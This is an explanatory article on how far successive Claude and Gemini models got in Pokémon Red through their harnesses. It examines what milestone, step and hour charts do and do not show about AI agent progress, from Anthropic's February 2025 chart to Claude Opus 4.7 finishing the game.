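# Pokémon Milestones as Informal Measures of Progress in AI Agents

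## How language models play Pokémon and how progress is counted

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can play Pokémon video games if software shows them the screen and carries out the button presses they choose. Since February 2025, developers, hobbyists and commentators have tracked how far successive models get, and many of them see the results as a sign of progress in long, self-directed work. David Hershey, the Anthropic employee behind the public stream Claude Plays Pokémon, said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted a way to see how Claude copes with a very long task.

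A new model may get further in the game than the last one because it is more capable. It may also have had better software around it, more time, more luck, or a fuller memory of published walkthroughs. To tell these explanations apart, readers need to know something about the game, what the model receives and does at each step, and what the charts measure.

### The game and its milestones

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are 1996 role-playing games for Nintendo's Game Boy that differ only in a few of the creatures that appear. The player guides a young trainer through towns, roads and caves, catching creatures called Pokémon and training them to fight. Battles are turn-based, so the player can take any amount of time over each move. Eight towns have a gym, and the player earns a badge by beating each gym's leader. With all eight badges, the player can cross Victory Road, a cave full of boulder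 puzzles, and face four strong trainers known as the Elite Four and then the Champion. Beating the Champion completes the story. An average human player needs about 26 hours to finish the story, according to the blog post *claude plays pokemon*, an early account of Hershey's set-up.

A milestone is a recognisable event in the game's story, such as leaving a town or winning a badge. The early ones come in a fixed order. The player chooses a first Pokémon, fetches a parcel for Professor Oak, crosses Viridian Forest to Pewter City, beats the gym leader Brock for the Boulder Badge, and goes through the caves of Mt. Moon to Cerulean City. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) puts everything up to the end of Cerulean City, including the second badge, at roughly a fifth of the game.

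After Mt. Moon, the order becomes less fixed. A player can leave Cerulean City without beating its gym leader, Misty, and walk on to Vermilion City, so a chart of places visited may show progress where a chart of badges shows none. In normal play, Misty's badge still has to come next, because it lets the player use Cut, a move that clears small trees, and one of those trees blocks the Vermilion gym. According to *Badge sequence*, a page on the fan-written encyclopedia Bulbapedia, the Soul Badge must come before the Volcano Badge because it lets the player travel over water to the island where the Volcano Badge is won, and the Earth Badge must come last because its gym stays shut until the player has the other seven. Otherwise, the middle badges can come in almost any order. In Pokémon Crystal, a later game with sixteen badges, the first eight come in a mostly fixed order, and the player can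 then win the other eight in any order.

A chart with story events on its vertical axis therefore needs a chosen order for them. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) plots two runs (a run is one playthrough by one model from a fresh start) and uses the second run's order where the two differ. The second run went through the Seafoam Islands, a hard dungeon that players can skip, while the first reached the same destination by another route.

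The milestones also vary in difficulty. To use Cut, the player must obtain the item that teaches it, catch a Pokémon able to learn it, add that Pokémon to the team and teach it the move. A chart of badges shows none of these steps. The Safari Zone holds two more such moves, but the player is removed after 500 steps. Some obstacles also involve luck. The Vermilion gym has two switches hidden in rubbish bins, and a wrong guess moves them to different bins at random, as the guide *The 8 Badges* explains.

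Test designers decide how much progress counts as a milestone. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of tests built on Game Boy games, counts one subgoal per badge and then the championship, and detects each by matching the message that appears on the screen. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) sets fifteen milestones in Pokémon Emerald, the last of which is defeating the first gym leader, so an agent can reach fourteen of them without earning a badge.

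### One step of the loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot press buttons or keep time by itself, and it runs only when other software calls it. That software is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. A model that a harness runs in a loop towards a goal is called an agent.

In a typical Pokémon harness, an emulator runs the old game on a modern computer. The harness takes a screenshot and often also reads facts such as the player's position from the game's memory, which it passes to the model as game-state text. The model receives the screenshot and any game-state text, reasons in writing about the situation, and then requests button presses. The harness presses the buttons, waits for the game to respond and takes a new screenshot. One pass through this loop is a step, also called an "action", "turn" or "interaction".

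A single step can include several button presses. The harness described in *claude plays pokemon* let Claude send a list such as A, B, Start, a pause, Up, Up, Right. Engadget points out that the model receives nothing while the list plays out, so if the second press walks the character into a tree, the later presses are wasted and the model can't detect this until the next screenshot. Long lists save steps when the model has judged the scene correctly, but set it back when it hasn't.

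### Why a run needs notes

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the harness must resend the instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of past actions at every turn. All of this has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. For the early Claude harness, the window was 200,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning and game data, the window fills after 200 steps, and a run can last for tens of thousands of steps.

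A larger context window only partly helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, but *Gemini 2.5* reports, as an anecdotal observation, that the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

Harnesses work around the limit by using summaries as the model's memory. In the early Claude harness, once the conversation passed a set number of turns, the model summarized recent events, and the harness deleted the conversation and started a new one with the summary. The Gemini harness did this every 100 turns and condensed the accumulated summaries every 1,000. Many harnesses also provide note files that the model can write, revise and read later.

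Language models keep notes imperfectly, and errors in the notes persist. Claude once recorded that it was outside a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, when the building was an ordinary house. Another time, it escaped from Mt. Moon by letting its whole team faint, mistakenly concluded that it had crossed the caves, and deleted its notes on them. *Gemini 2.5* describes false beliefs that spread through goals and summaries and took a very long time to clear.

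The quality of the notes varies by model. Anthropic compares two of its own models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town, and two of its 31 note files covered caterpillar Pokémon in almost the same words. Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files in folders, a list of lessons from its own failures, and three badges. These are single examples picked by the company that sells both models, but they show how each model was working, which a badge count leaves out.

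### What help a harness gives

Harnesses differ most in how much they do for the model that a human player does unaided.

**Coordinates and game-state text** give the model information it would otherwise have to read from the screen. Models in early 2025 were poor at interpreting Game Boy graphics, so Hershey gave Claude a readout from the game's memory: location, money, badges, items, and the health and moves of each Pokémon. Gemini's harness supplied similar text. When its developer removed the images for one stretch of the game, the model played about as well as before, which suggests that it relied mostly on the text. A vision-only harness provides only screenshots. The blog post *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased on the fable 5 launch page* examined nine open-source harnesses and found that some advertised as seeing only the screen still read coordinates from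 memory, and that in one the screenshot never reached the model.

Marking the walkable tiles means the model doesn't have to judge where a wall ends and a path begins. A child can tell the difference at a glance, but Claude repeatedly tried to walk through solid walls.

**Path-finding tools** plan routes for the model. Claude named a square on the current screen, and ordinary code found the shortest way there and pressed the buttons. Gemini's tool was a second copy of Gemini, instructed to reason through a route. A commenter on the forum post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argued that Gemini's tool was the bigger advantage because it could plan a path halfway across an explored map, whereas Claude first had to know which way to head.

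**Maps** replace the sense of place that people build up as they explore. Gemini's harness kept a text map that filled in as the character moved and recorded the kind of ground on each square. Joel Zhang, the independent developer who built the harness, defends the feature in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), arguing that humans form mental maps naturally and the language models of the time could not. *Research Notes* describes a lighter version in which the model writes its own labels for doors and buildings, and the harness stores them permanently.

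**A critic** is a second copy of the model, instructed to look for mistakes. It replaces a player's ability to notice that they are going in circles. Gemini's critic reviewed the play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. Zhang warns that these suggestions, which came from what the model had learned about the game in training, were often wrong.

**Hints** tell the model things that a human player would work out or ask a friend. Some are general advice in the standing instructions, while others are specific. During Gemini's first run, Zhang told it to speak twice to a particular villain to get a key, and he justified this as a way around a bug in the game. He also added a helper for the boulder puzzles of Victory Road.

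There is no agreed standard for how much help is fair. With almost no help, the game was close to unplayable for the models of spring 2025. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to get out of the bedroom where the game begins. With enough help, the software plays the game instead of the model. Hershey told Engadget he could have programmed a route for Claude to follow, but that would have tested only whether Claude follows instructions. Any milestone therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and the help often changes from one model to the next.

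### Milestones, steps and hours

Charts of these runs plot some combination of the furthest milestone reached, the number of steps taken and the hours elapsed. The choice of measures can determine which model looks better. For example, a hypothetical model X thinks for a long time and then sends several button presses at once, while a hypothetical model Y acts quickly and in small moves. After the third badge, Y gets lost in a cave and never gets out.

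| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per step | 36 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Steps to the third badge | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours to the third badge | 100 | 50 |
| Average presses per step | 6 | 2 |
| Presses to the third badge | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Furthest milestone when the run stops | Fifth badge | Third badge |

X needs half as many steps as Y to reach the same milestones, but takes twice as many hours. If both runs had stopped after 50 hours, Y would have reached more milestones.

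Counting steps and measuring time can rank the same runs differently. In a contest that Karten and colleagues ran on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, the entry that finished in the fewest steps, 649, ranked fifth by time. The winner took 1,608 steps but needed just over 40 minutes, because its team had used a language model to draft the strategy and then trained small, fast neural networks to carry it out. Among language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash takes less time per action than Gemini 2.5 Pro but needs more actions to make progress. Google's report plots hours to account for this difference, but hours also depend on how fast the company's servers respond. Anthropic's first chart counted actions, so the two companies' curves would not be directly comparable even if their harnesses were the same.

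Step counts can also mislead, because studies define a step differently. Karten and colleagues count one action each time the agent outputs button presses, however many there are. For Pleines and colleagues, who trained a small neural network from scratch instead of using a language model, a step is exactly one press, and a short dialogue takes at least ten. By that measure, skilled human players took about 11,000 steps to reach Cerulean City. A language model that got there in 11,000 actions, as Karten and colleagues count them, would have generated 11,000 separate responses and might have pressed several times as many buttons as the human players.

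## Anthropic's first milestone chart, February 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. To show what the model could do, the company published *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), a blog post about a new option for Claude to reason at length before answering. The post charts how far successive versions of Claude Sonnet got in Pokémon Red. Anthropic had released all of them within a year, so many readers saw the chart as a sign of rapid progress.

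### From side project to product launch

The chart grew out of a side project that David Hershey took up in June 2024. His job was to help Anthropic's customers build agents, and he wanted to practise building them himself. In an interview for MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), he said he chose the most enjoyable task he could think of. A colleague had already connected Claude to the game as a small test. Hershey tried some published agent designs, including Voyager, which was built for Minecraft, and then wrote his own.

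The game gradually became what Hershey called a measuring stick. He explained that most tests of language models grade one response to one prompt, and very few check whether a model can take in new information, try something else and keep going for hours. Ten hours of work is hard to grade, but anyone can see whether the player has beaten a gym leader. Hershey also wanted to watch Claude in a setting that Anthropic had not trained it for. Claude had memorised some facts about the game, such as the names of the gym leaders, but according to *claude plays pokemon*, its standing instructions were not to trust that knowledge.

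At first, Hershey reported Claude's progress only to colleagues, in an internal chat channel. He considered showing the project publicly in October 2024 with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that model got stuck so early that he expected the show to last about 12 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first to beat gym leaders. In Inc.'s *Anthropic's Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* (2025), Dianne Penn, who led research for Anthropic's product team, said the company included the result in its launch because it wanted tests that more people could understand. The chart was therefore partly publicity, and Anthropic had good reason to choose a test on which its new model was far ahead.

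### Where the lines end

The horizontal axis shows the number of interactions, which this report calls steps. The milestones on the vertical axis are collecting certain items, reaching certain areas and defeating certain bosses. Each line shows one model's progress. Anthropic gave no table of values, so the end points have to be read from the chart or taken from what people at the company said about it.

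Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders, the last of them Lt. Surge in Vermilion City. The forum writer Julian Bradshaw estimated in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), from a close reading of the chart's axis, that the third badge took about 35,000 actions.

The results for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are less clear. VIVE's *Claude 3.7* (2025), a post on a headset maker's blog, reports that the upgraded version's line ends at Viridian Forest, and Inc. also reports that the previous model got stuck there. According to Inc., the original version caught a Pokémon and left Pallet Town, the starting area. Hershey described less progress in the MLOps Community interview, saying that the original got out of the house and wandered about, while the upgraded version got its first Pokémon and went a little further.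 All of these accounts put both versions well short of the first badge.

Bradshaw also calculated that the chart's run of 35,000 actions would have lasted about 140 hours at the pace of the public stream. The same model had taken about 12,000 actions in 48 hours on the stream, or 250 an hour. Hershey's figure of 16,884 actions in roughly three days implies a similar speed.

### What Anthropic said about the harness and about agents

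In a one-sentence description of the harness, Anthropic said that Claude had "basic memory", received screen pixels, and could call functions to press buttons and move the character. This setup let Claude keep playing past the limit of its context window, for tens of thousands of interactions.

The description leaves out game-state text, such as the readout from the game's memory that Claude had on the public stream. Days later, Hershey called that help "pretty minor". *Research Notes* suggests that it matters more. Its anonymous author ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two rival models on a simpler harness that Hershey had released. Without a line of text naming the current location, the models freely made one up and acted on it. If the run on the chart had the stream's readout, its result depended on more than the screen and a basic memory.

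Anthropic used the chart to support a claim about agents in general. It credited Claude's progress to extended thinking and training for agent tasks, and it expected the model's ability to "maintain focus and accomplish open-ended goals" to help developers build many kinds of agent. Just before the Pokémon chart, the post shows results on OSWorld, a test in which models operate an ordinary computer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts only slightly ahead of its predecessor on that test, and the gap widens as both take more steps. Together, the two charts are reasonable evidence that the new model made better use of a long run than the old one.

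The chart doesn't show why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the older models. According to Inc., Hershey said the new Pokémon skills came directly from extended thinking. To test that, Anthropic would have needed to run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off, and its post reports no such run. The older models lacked extended thinking, but they also differed in their training.

The launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, states that the model outperformed "all previous models" in Anthropic's Pokémon tests, but the chart covers only the Sonnet line. It leaves out Claude 3 Opus, a larger model that Anthropic had released in March 2024.

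### What Anthropic did not publish

Each line on the chart could show a single run, a typical run or the best of several. In a social media thread quoted by Futurism, Anthropic wrote that a researcher had tried an early preview of the model the week before, and that the model beat the first gym leader within hours and the second days later. That timing would fit a single run of about 140 hours, but Anthropic did not say whether this was the run on the chart.

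The number of actions is a poor measure of the computing power used, because a model that thinks at length uses far more computation per action than one that doesn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have needed many times the computation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to take the same number of actions. Cost alone would hardly have prevented repeat runs, since 35,000 steps would have cost an outside customer roughly $500 to $1,000 at the prices reported in *Research Notes*.

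Anthropic did not say how it chose the milestones on the chart's axis, or whether it chose them before seeing the results.

Hershey told MLOps Community that he had simplified the harness over time, and that his most common change for a new model was to delete instructions written to stop earlier models making silly mistakes. Without those instructions, the new model played much better. This makes it difficult to compare the models fairly. If the chart's results for older models came from runs made in 2024, the models had different harnesses. If Hershey reran the older models on the 2025 harness, they may have lacked instructions they needed.

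The older models' step budgets are also unknown. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ran for at least 14,000 steps and was still in the second town at that point, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet took more than twice as many steps to win its third badge.

### Why equal spacing does not mean equal difficulty

Hershey told Inc. that progress in video games is "often measurable and linear". The early events in Pokémon Red do come in a set order, but the steps between them aren't equal. A chart that spaces them evenly therefore only ranks how far each model got. A line that ends twice as high doesn't represent twice the ability, and a steep stretch may only mean that the designer listed several easy events close together.

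The number of actions needed to get from one milestone to the next varies widely. In *Research Notes*, a model could typically choose its first Pokémon and reach the next town to collect Professor Oak's parcel within about 2,000 steps. In Bradshaw's account of the public stream, Claude took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon on one run. At 250 actions an hour, that is about 19,500 actions, more than half of what the run on the chart needed for all three badges. On an axis with one mark each for choosing a Pokémon, fetching the parcel and leaving Mt. Moon, each milestone would add the same height.

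Milestones also test different abilities. To leave a house in Pokémon Red, the player has to stand on a mat by the wall and press down. One commenter on Bradshaw's post remembered failing to work this out at eight or nine. The models in *Research Notes* had trouble even earlier, in the bedroom upstairs. They usually headed for the bed or a plant, mistaking it for the staircase, and then took 50 to 70 actions or more to find the real one. The first milestone therefore largely tests whether a model can recognize objects on the screen and knows a convention of old games. Claude 3.0 Sonnet's failure there is weak evidence about whether it could have stuck to a plan for hours.

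A small improvement can also let a model pass several milestones at once. Hershey compared this to spreadsheets, where a model that becomes just good enough to click the right cell can suddenly do the whole job. He told Engadget that Claude might lack only a "tiny set of skills" needed to finish the game. The chart doesn't show whether the large gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reflects a broad gain in ability or the removal of one or two obstacles.

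The choice of milestones also changes the comparison between the older models. Claude 3.0 Sonnet and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would all score zero on a chart that counted only badges, so the appearance of steady improvement before Claude 3.7 Sonnet depends entirely on the small early events.

### The same model in public

Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at the game around the launch, which let outsiders compare several more runs of the same model with the chart.

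| Run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Actions | Badges |
|---|---|---|
| Run on Anthropic's chart | About 35,000 | 3 |
| Second public run | 35,000 | 2 |
| Later public run | More than 200,000 | 3 |

The second public run is the closest match, because Anthropic abandoned it, still one badge short, at almost exactly the point where the third badge appears on the chart. According to Bradshaw, Claude had not worked out that it needed to talk to Bill, a character who lives north of Cerulean City, and kept walking in circles and re-entering the same buildings.

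Anthropic then gave Claude a better memory system, with separate files for short-term and long-term notes. A later run still had three badges after more than 200,000 actions, nearly six times as many as the run on the chart. According to *Research Notes*, in the spring of 2025 Claude entered Mt. Moon more than a hundred times, each time getting stuck, using one of its Pokémon to dig back to the entrance and starting again.

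Luck may not explain all of the difference between these runs, because the harness also changed. The difference still limits what can be concluded from a single line on the chart. At 35,000 actions, the same model had two badges in one run and three in another, so a one-badge gap between two models with one run each would be weak evidence that either was better. The gap on the chart is much larger. Both public runs in the table went well beyond Viridian Forest, where the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had stopped, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably the better player, though these runs don't establish by how much.

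The long run also shows the danger of extending the chart's highest line, which ends on a success, to a fourth and fifth badge. In launch week, Hershey told The Information that he suspected Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not finish the game, and that even if it escaped Mt. Moon, it would struggle with the step limit in the Safari Zone. *On Getting Unstuck* notes that Claude beat Pokémon Red only after more than a year of trials and new models.

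## Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.7 on Pokémon Red

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red by beating the Champion in May 2026, fifteen months and seven models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned three badges. David Hershey kept the public stream running throughout that time and moved it to newer models as Anthropic released them. Much of the detail about the later runs comes from the stream's viewers, especially from *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (Bradshaw and a friend, 2026), a forum post that the friend drafted and Bradshaw edited.

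| Model | Furthest point in the story | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges | More than 200,000 in one run |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | No further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reached the same point faster |
| Opus 4.5 | Eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road | About 230,000 |
| Opus 4.6 | Eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 to reach Victory Road |
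| Opus 4.7 | Finished the game | Uncertain |

### Better notes, same obstacles

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Its launch post, *Claude 4*, states that Opus 4 "dramatically outperforms all previous models on memory capabilities" and uses Pokémon as its example. When developers gave Opus 4 access to files, it wrote itself a "Navigation Guide" to the game. According to *Anthropic debuts new Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus models*, the guide included advice such as "If stuck, try OPPOSITE approach".

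The launch post includes a picture of the guide but no badge count and no update to the February chart. A WIRED reporter asked Hershey in person and learned that Opus 4 had won three badges, the same number as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had published the chart when its new model was far ahead, but for Opus 4 it published a picture of the model's notes instead. The notes may well have been better than any earlier model's, but the post also says they improved performance on agent tasks, and Opus 4's story progress in Pokémon was no better than its predecessor's.

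9to5Mac reported another launch claim, that Opus 4 could play Pokémon as an agent for 24 hours, compared with 45 minutes for the previous version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already played in public for days at a time, so the 45 minutes can't be the length of a run. It may be how long the model played sensibly before losing its way. If so, the figure depends on someone's judgment of when that happened and is hard to compare with a badge count.

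The public stream also used a different memory system from the one in the launch post. The harness created a single memory file for Opus 4, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create any number of files. Hershey considered the single file much better. He also noticed that because Opus 4 kept a better record of events, it would write that it was frustrated after spending 100 steps on one problem. He therefore had to put more effort into reassuring it that nothing was wrong.

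Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed later in 2025 and got no further. For months, the models got stuck at the same two places: the Team Rocket Hideout, a basement maze where arrow tiles send the player sliding, and the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader, which is behind a tree the player must cut down. The newer models reached this part of the game faster than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. A chart of the furthest milestone would show four models in a row with no improvement, which understates what they could do.

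Poor vision is a plausible reason for the stall. A model that can't tell a cuttable tree from the scenery gains little from better notes about where it has been. On MMMU, a test of questions about images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 75%, almost five points more than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 scored only a point and a half higher than 3.7 Sonnet. Forum readers discussing the launch pointed out that 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had earned new badges, had also made the larger gain in vision. This is only a correlation across three models, but later runs fit the pattern fairly well.

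### Opus 4.5 and two buildings

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first model to get past both obstacles. It recognised doors, gyms and shops as soon as they came on screen, and it could repeat a route it had written down. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, compared with roughly 19,500 in one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs.

Claude still got stuck at Erika's gym for about 8,000 steps. It walked in circles around the building and, because its notes connected the gym with the move Cut, tried to cut through the roof. It eventually left for the Team Rocket Hideout, where it spent 9,000 steps near a pair of arrow tiles that were the only way forward. It stood beside them dozens of times but seldom mentioned them in its reasoning. When it returned to the gym, more than 13,000 steps after leaving, it almost immediately found the tree it had to cut.

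The harness had changed in the meantime. The forum user Joshua Levine posted part of Hershey's own list of changes for Opus 4.5:

- The path-finding tool could now plan routes over water, using the move Surf.
- It no longer sent the character across arrow tiles or teleport tiles, which Claude had been hitting by accident.
- When the character did slide, the harness waited for it to stop before taking the next screenshot.
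- The tool could now use the side entrances of gatehouses.

The two changes for arrow tiles made the Team Rocket Hideout easier, one of the places where earlier models had stalled. Opus 4.5's success there therefore can't be attributed entirely to a better model. Hershey also removed several tailored instructions at about the same time, which would have made the game harder. None of the four changes helps with Erika's tree, so that milestone is better evidence of an improvement in the model.

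After that, the run slowed sharply. Bradshaw's 2026 post gives step counts for the main obstacles, and another viewer recorded that Claude was still in Victory Road at about 230,000 steps.

| Part of Opus 4.5's run | Steps | Share of 230,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before Silph Co. | 29,000 | 13% |
| Silph Co. | Just over 50,000 | 22% |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 | 3% |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | 49% |
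| Everything else, including Victory Road | About 31,000 | 13% |

Opus 4.5 spent about 162,000 steps, or 70% of the run, in two buildings. The first, Silph Co., is an office block with many floors and locked doors. The doors open with the Card Key, which lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and mostly failed to notice them, even though the harness put a small text label on their squares. On the rare occasions when it noticed the key, it often mistook it for a character with nothing useful to say. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks before picking up the key on a trip that looked much like the others.

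In the Cinnabar Mansion, switches open some barriers and close others, and the player has to work out the pattern to reach the Secret Key. Opus 4.5 couldn't figure out which switches moved which barriers. It also wrote wrong conclusions in its notes and then relied on them. Bradshaw's friend compared its eventual success to monkeys typing Shakespeare.

If that comparison is fair, the step counts for these buildings depend mostly on luck. If each trip through Silph Co. had the same small chance of ending with the key, the number of trips needed would follow a geometric distribution, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. The same model could easily have taken 15,000 steps in a second run, or 120,000 in a third. Since the two buildings account for most of the run, the total of 230,000 is a poor estimate of how long Opus 4.5 would usually take to get that far.

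Opus 4.5 did much better in the Safari Zone, whose step limit Hershey had expected to trouble Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It searched the area methodically and collected Surf, but left behind the Gold Teeth, which the player trades for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. Claude had mentioned Strength earlier but hadn't acted on it. After the Mansion, it worked out what it was missing and used its notes to go straight back. The mistake and the recovery are both good evidence about how the model handles a long task, but they don't appear on a badge chart.

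### Victory Road in 30,000 steps

Opus 4.5 was still in Victory Road when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Hershey restarted the game with the new model. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, roughly a seventh of what Opus 4.5 had needed, but then got stuck in the same place for months.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached the same furthest milestone, though Opus 4.6 took fewer steps. Some of that difference must be luck, given how Opus 4.5 spent its time in the two buildings. But Opus 4.6 had to pass the same buildings, and it reached Victory Road in about as many steps as Opus 4.5 had taken before entering Silph Co. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

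Anthropic compared the notes that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4.6 had written after 14,000 steps each. At that point, Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and Opus 4.6 had three badges. Sonnet 3.5 had written down what characters in the game told it, whether or not the information was useful. Opus 4.6 had recorded tactics, such as which move to use against an opponent that puts its target to sleep, and a reminder that the bag holds only 20 items.

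At step 14,557, Opus 4.6 noted that a long wall on a basement floor was solid all the way along, and the same file has advice on mazes of spinning tiles, which suggests it was in the Team Rocket Hideout. If the notes come from the run that viewers followed, Opus 4.6 took nearly half of its 30,000 steps to win the first three badges and won the other five in the remaining 16,000. The gap between the two models in Anthropic's example would have looked much bigger at 30,000 steps and much smaller at 1,000.

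Both models took the same number of steps, but Anthropic doesn't state whether they used the same harness, and Hershey had been revising his for well over a year by the time Opus 4.6 appeared. The three-badge gap is large enough that the newer model was very probably better, but it isn't possible to tell from this example how much of the gap came from its notes.

BrowseComp tests how well agents search the web for facts that are hard to find. Anthropic let each model summarize its earlier work when the context window filled up, much as the Pokémon harness does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for this. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. The three models rank in the same order on Pokémon Red, where Sonnet 4.5 stalled early, Opus 4.5 reached Victory Road slowly, and Opus 4.6 got there fast. Better use of summaries is therefore a reasonable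 explanation for part of the speed-up on Pokémon Red, although the newer models may also have been better at searching the web.

### Seeing the switches

Victory Road blocks the player with barriers that open when a boulder rests on a switch in the floor. The switch is a single tile with a slightly different pattern, and a player who can't see it has to push the boulder onto every reachable tile until the barrier opens. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle this way, but the later puzzles had more tiles to try, and after a while it started to doubt that there was a switch at all.

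Opus 4.7 could see the switches. Anthropic had advertised better vision in the new model, and viewers noticed it elsewhere too. The model could make out the trees that Cut removes, though it didn't always identify them as cuttable. Bradshaw and the friend thought the model finished the game because of its better vision.

A viewer who commented on the post disagreed. The viewer recalled that Opus 4.6 often saw the odd-looking tile but took it for an item or a decoration and ignored it. Sometimes it suggested in its reasoning that the tile might be a switch and pushed a boulder there on purpose. It once wrote a note describing what switches looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory files. It seldom stuck to the obvious plan of finding the unusual tile and then moving the boulder. The viewer concluded that much of what looked like poor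 vision was bad strategy, along with a poor memory for images.

The two accounts overlap. A model that sees the tile unclearly has less reason to treat it as important and is more likely to get distracted by a ladder. Clearer vision would make the right plan easier to find, even if the model were no better at planning. Opus 4.7's play suggests that reasoning was still a limit. In one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots both showed that a switch lay to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

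Luck may have helped as well. Earlier Claude models often used the move Dig to escape from a cave when they were stuck, which reset the puzzles. Opus 4.7 never had that option, because its team was full of Pokémon that couldn't learn Dig when it found the item that teaches the move, and it later threw the item away to make space. One commenter considered this important luck. Another thought Dig would only have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on its solutions and easily re-solved the same puzzles several times. The second argument is stronger because it rests on what the model did in the cave.

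Claude needed only a few attempts to win the final battles. After narrowly losing to the Champion, the player's rival Blue, it bought healing items and revives and remembered to use them in the rematch.

### Why observers called it gradual

Bradshaw and the friend attributed the win to small gains that added up until the model could get past the last obstacle, rather than to a breakthrough. They considered Opus 4.7 smarter than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but not by a big leap. *On Getting Unstuck* makes the same judgment, describing steady improvement in memory, spatial reasoning and the ability to drop a failing approach. However, its author learned of the win from Bradshaw and the friend's post, so this is not an independent observation.

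The structure of the game makes their reading plausible. A player must pass every compulsory obstacle to finish, so a single weakness can stop an otherwise capable model. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of passing each of 20 obstacles and a 1% chance of passing a twenty-first. It will finish less than 1% of the time. If a new version raises that 1% to 90%, it will finish about 74% of the time, even if it is no better at the other 20 obstacles. Counting only completed games would show a huge jump and miss that the model had improved at just one obstacle.

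Viewers saw roughly this pattern between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A modest gain in vision brought Opus 4.7 to the most famous milestone, though the model wasn't better at everything. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, couldn't work out where to use the Card Key, and left to do something else before it eventually solved the problem. By one account, it was also a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6. But it learned to avoid trainers it could see on the screen, which no earlier Claude had managed. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, by contrast, the number of steps fell sharply, in the largest recorded gain in speed, but the furthest milestone stayed the same.

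In spring 2025, Hershey suggested to Engadget that Claude might lack only a tiny set of skills needed to win. Later runs showed that individual obstacles did depend on narrow skills, such as recognising a tree or a switch, but that Claude lacked many of them and also needed better note-keeping.

Memorised knowledge also complicates the trend. Claude's training text included walkthroughs of Pokémon Red, and later versions recalled more of them, including that the way out of Cerulean City is past a cuttable tree on the east side, and roughly where to find several dungeon exits and important items. Each of these facts can save thousands of steps of searching. Bradshaw and the friend still attribute most of the performance to general ability, because the models showed little or no memory of how to solve individual puzzles, which took up most of the time.

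One reader asked whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 specifically on Pokémon. Another replied that the company would have done that much earlier if it had wanted to, and that the improvement looked like a continuation of earlier ones. This reasoning is sensible, but it does not rule out such training.

### What Hershey added and removed

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new tools, one of which let it enlarge part of the screen. Language models often pick out details better when the details fill more of the image, even though enlarging it adds no information. Hershey probably had the switches in Victory Road in mind, since he had watched two models miss them. Opus 4.7 saw the switches without the tool and instead used it to see which way the arrows pointed in the Team Rocket Hideout.

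The other tool saved screenshots, or parts of them, for later reference. Until then, Claude's notes had been text only, so anything it didn't describe was lost. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center because its blue roof looked like a shop's. When it then found the real shop, it checked its saved picture and worked out that the first building was the Pokémon Center. Bradshaw and the friend thought the tool was useful in small ways but not decisive.

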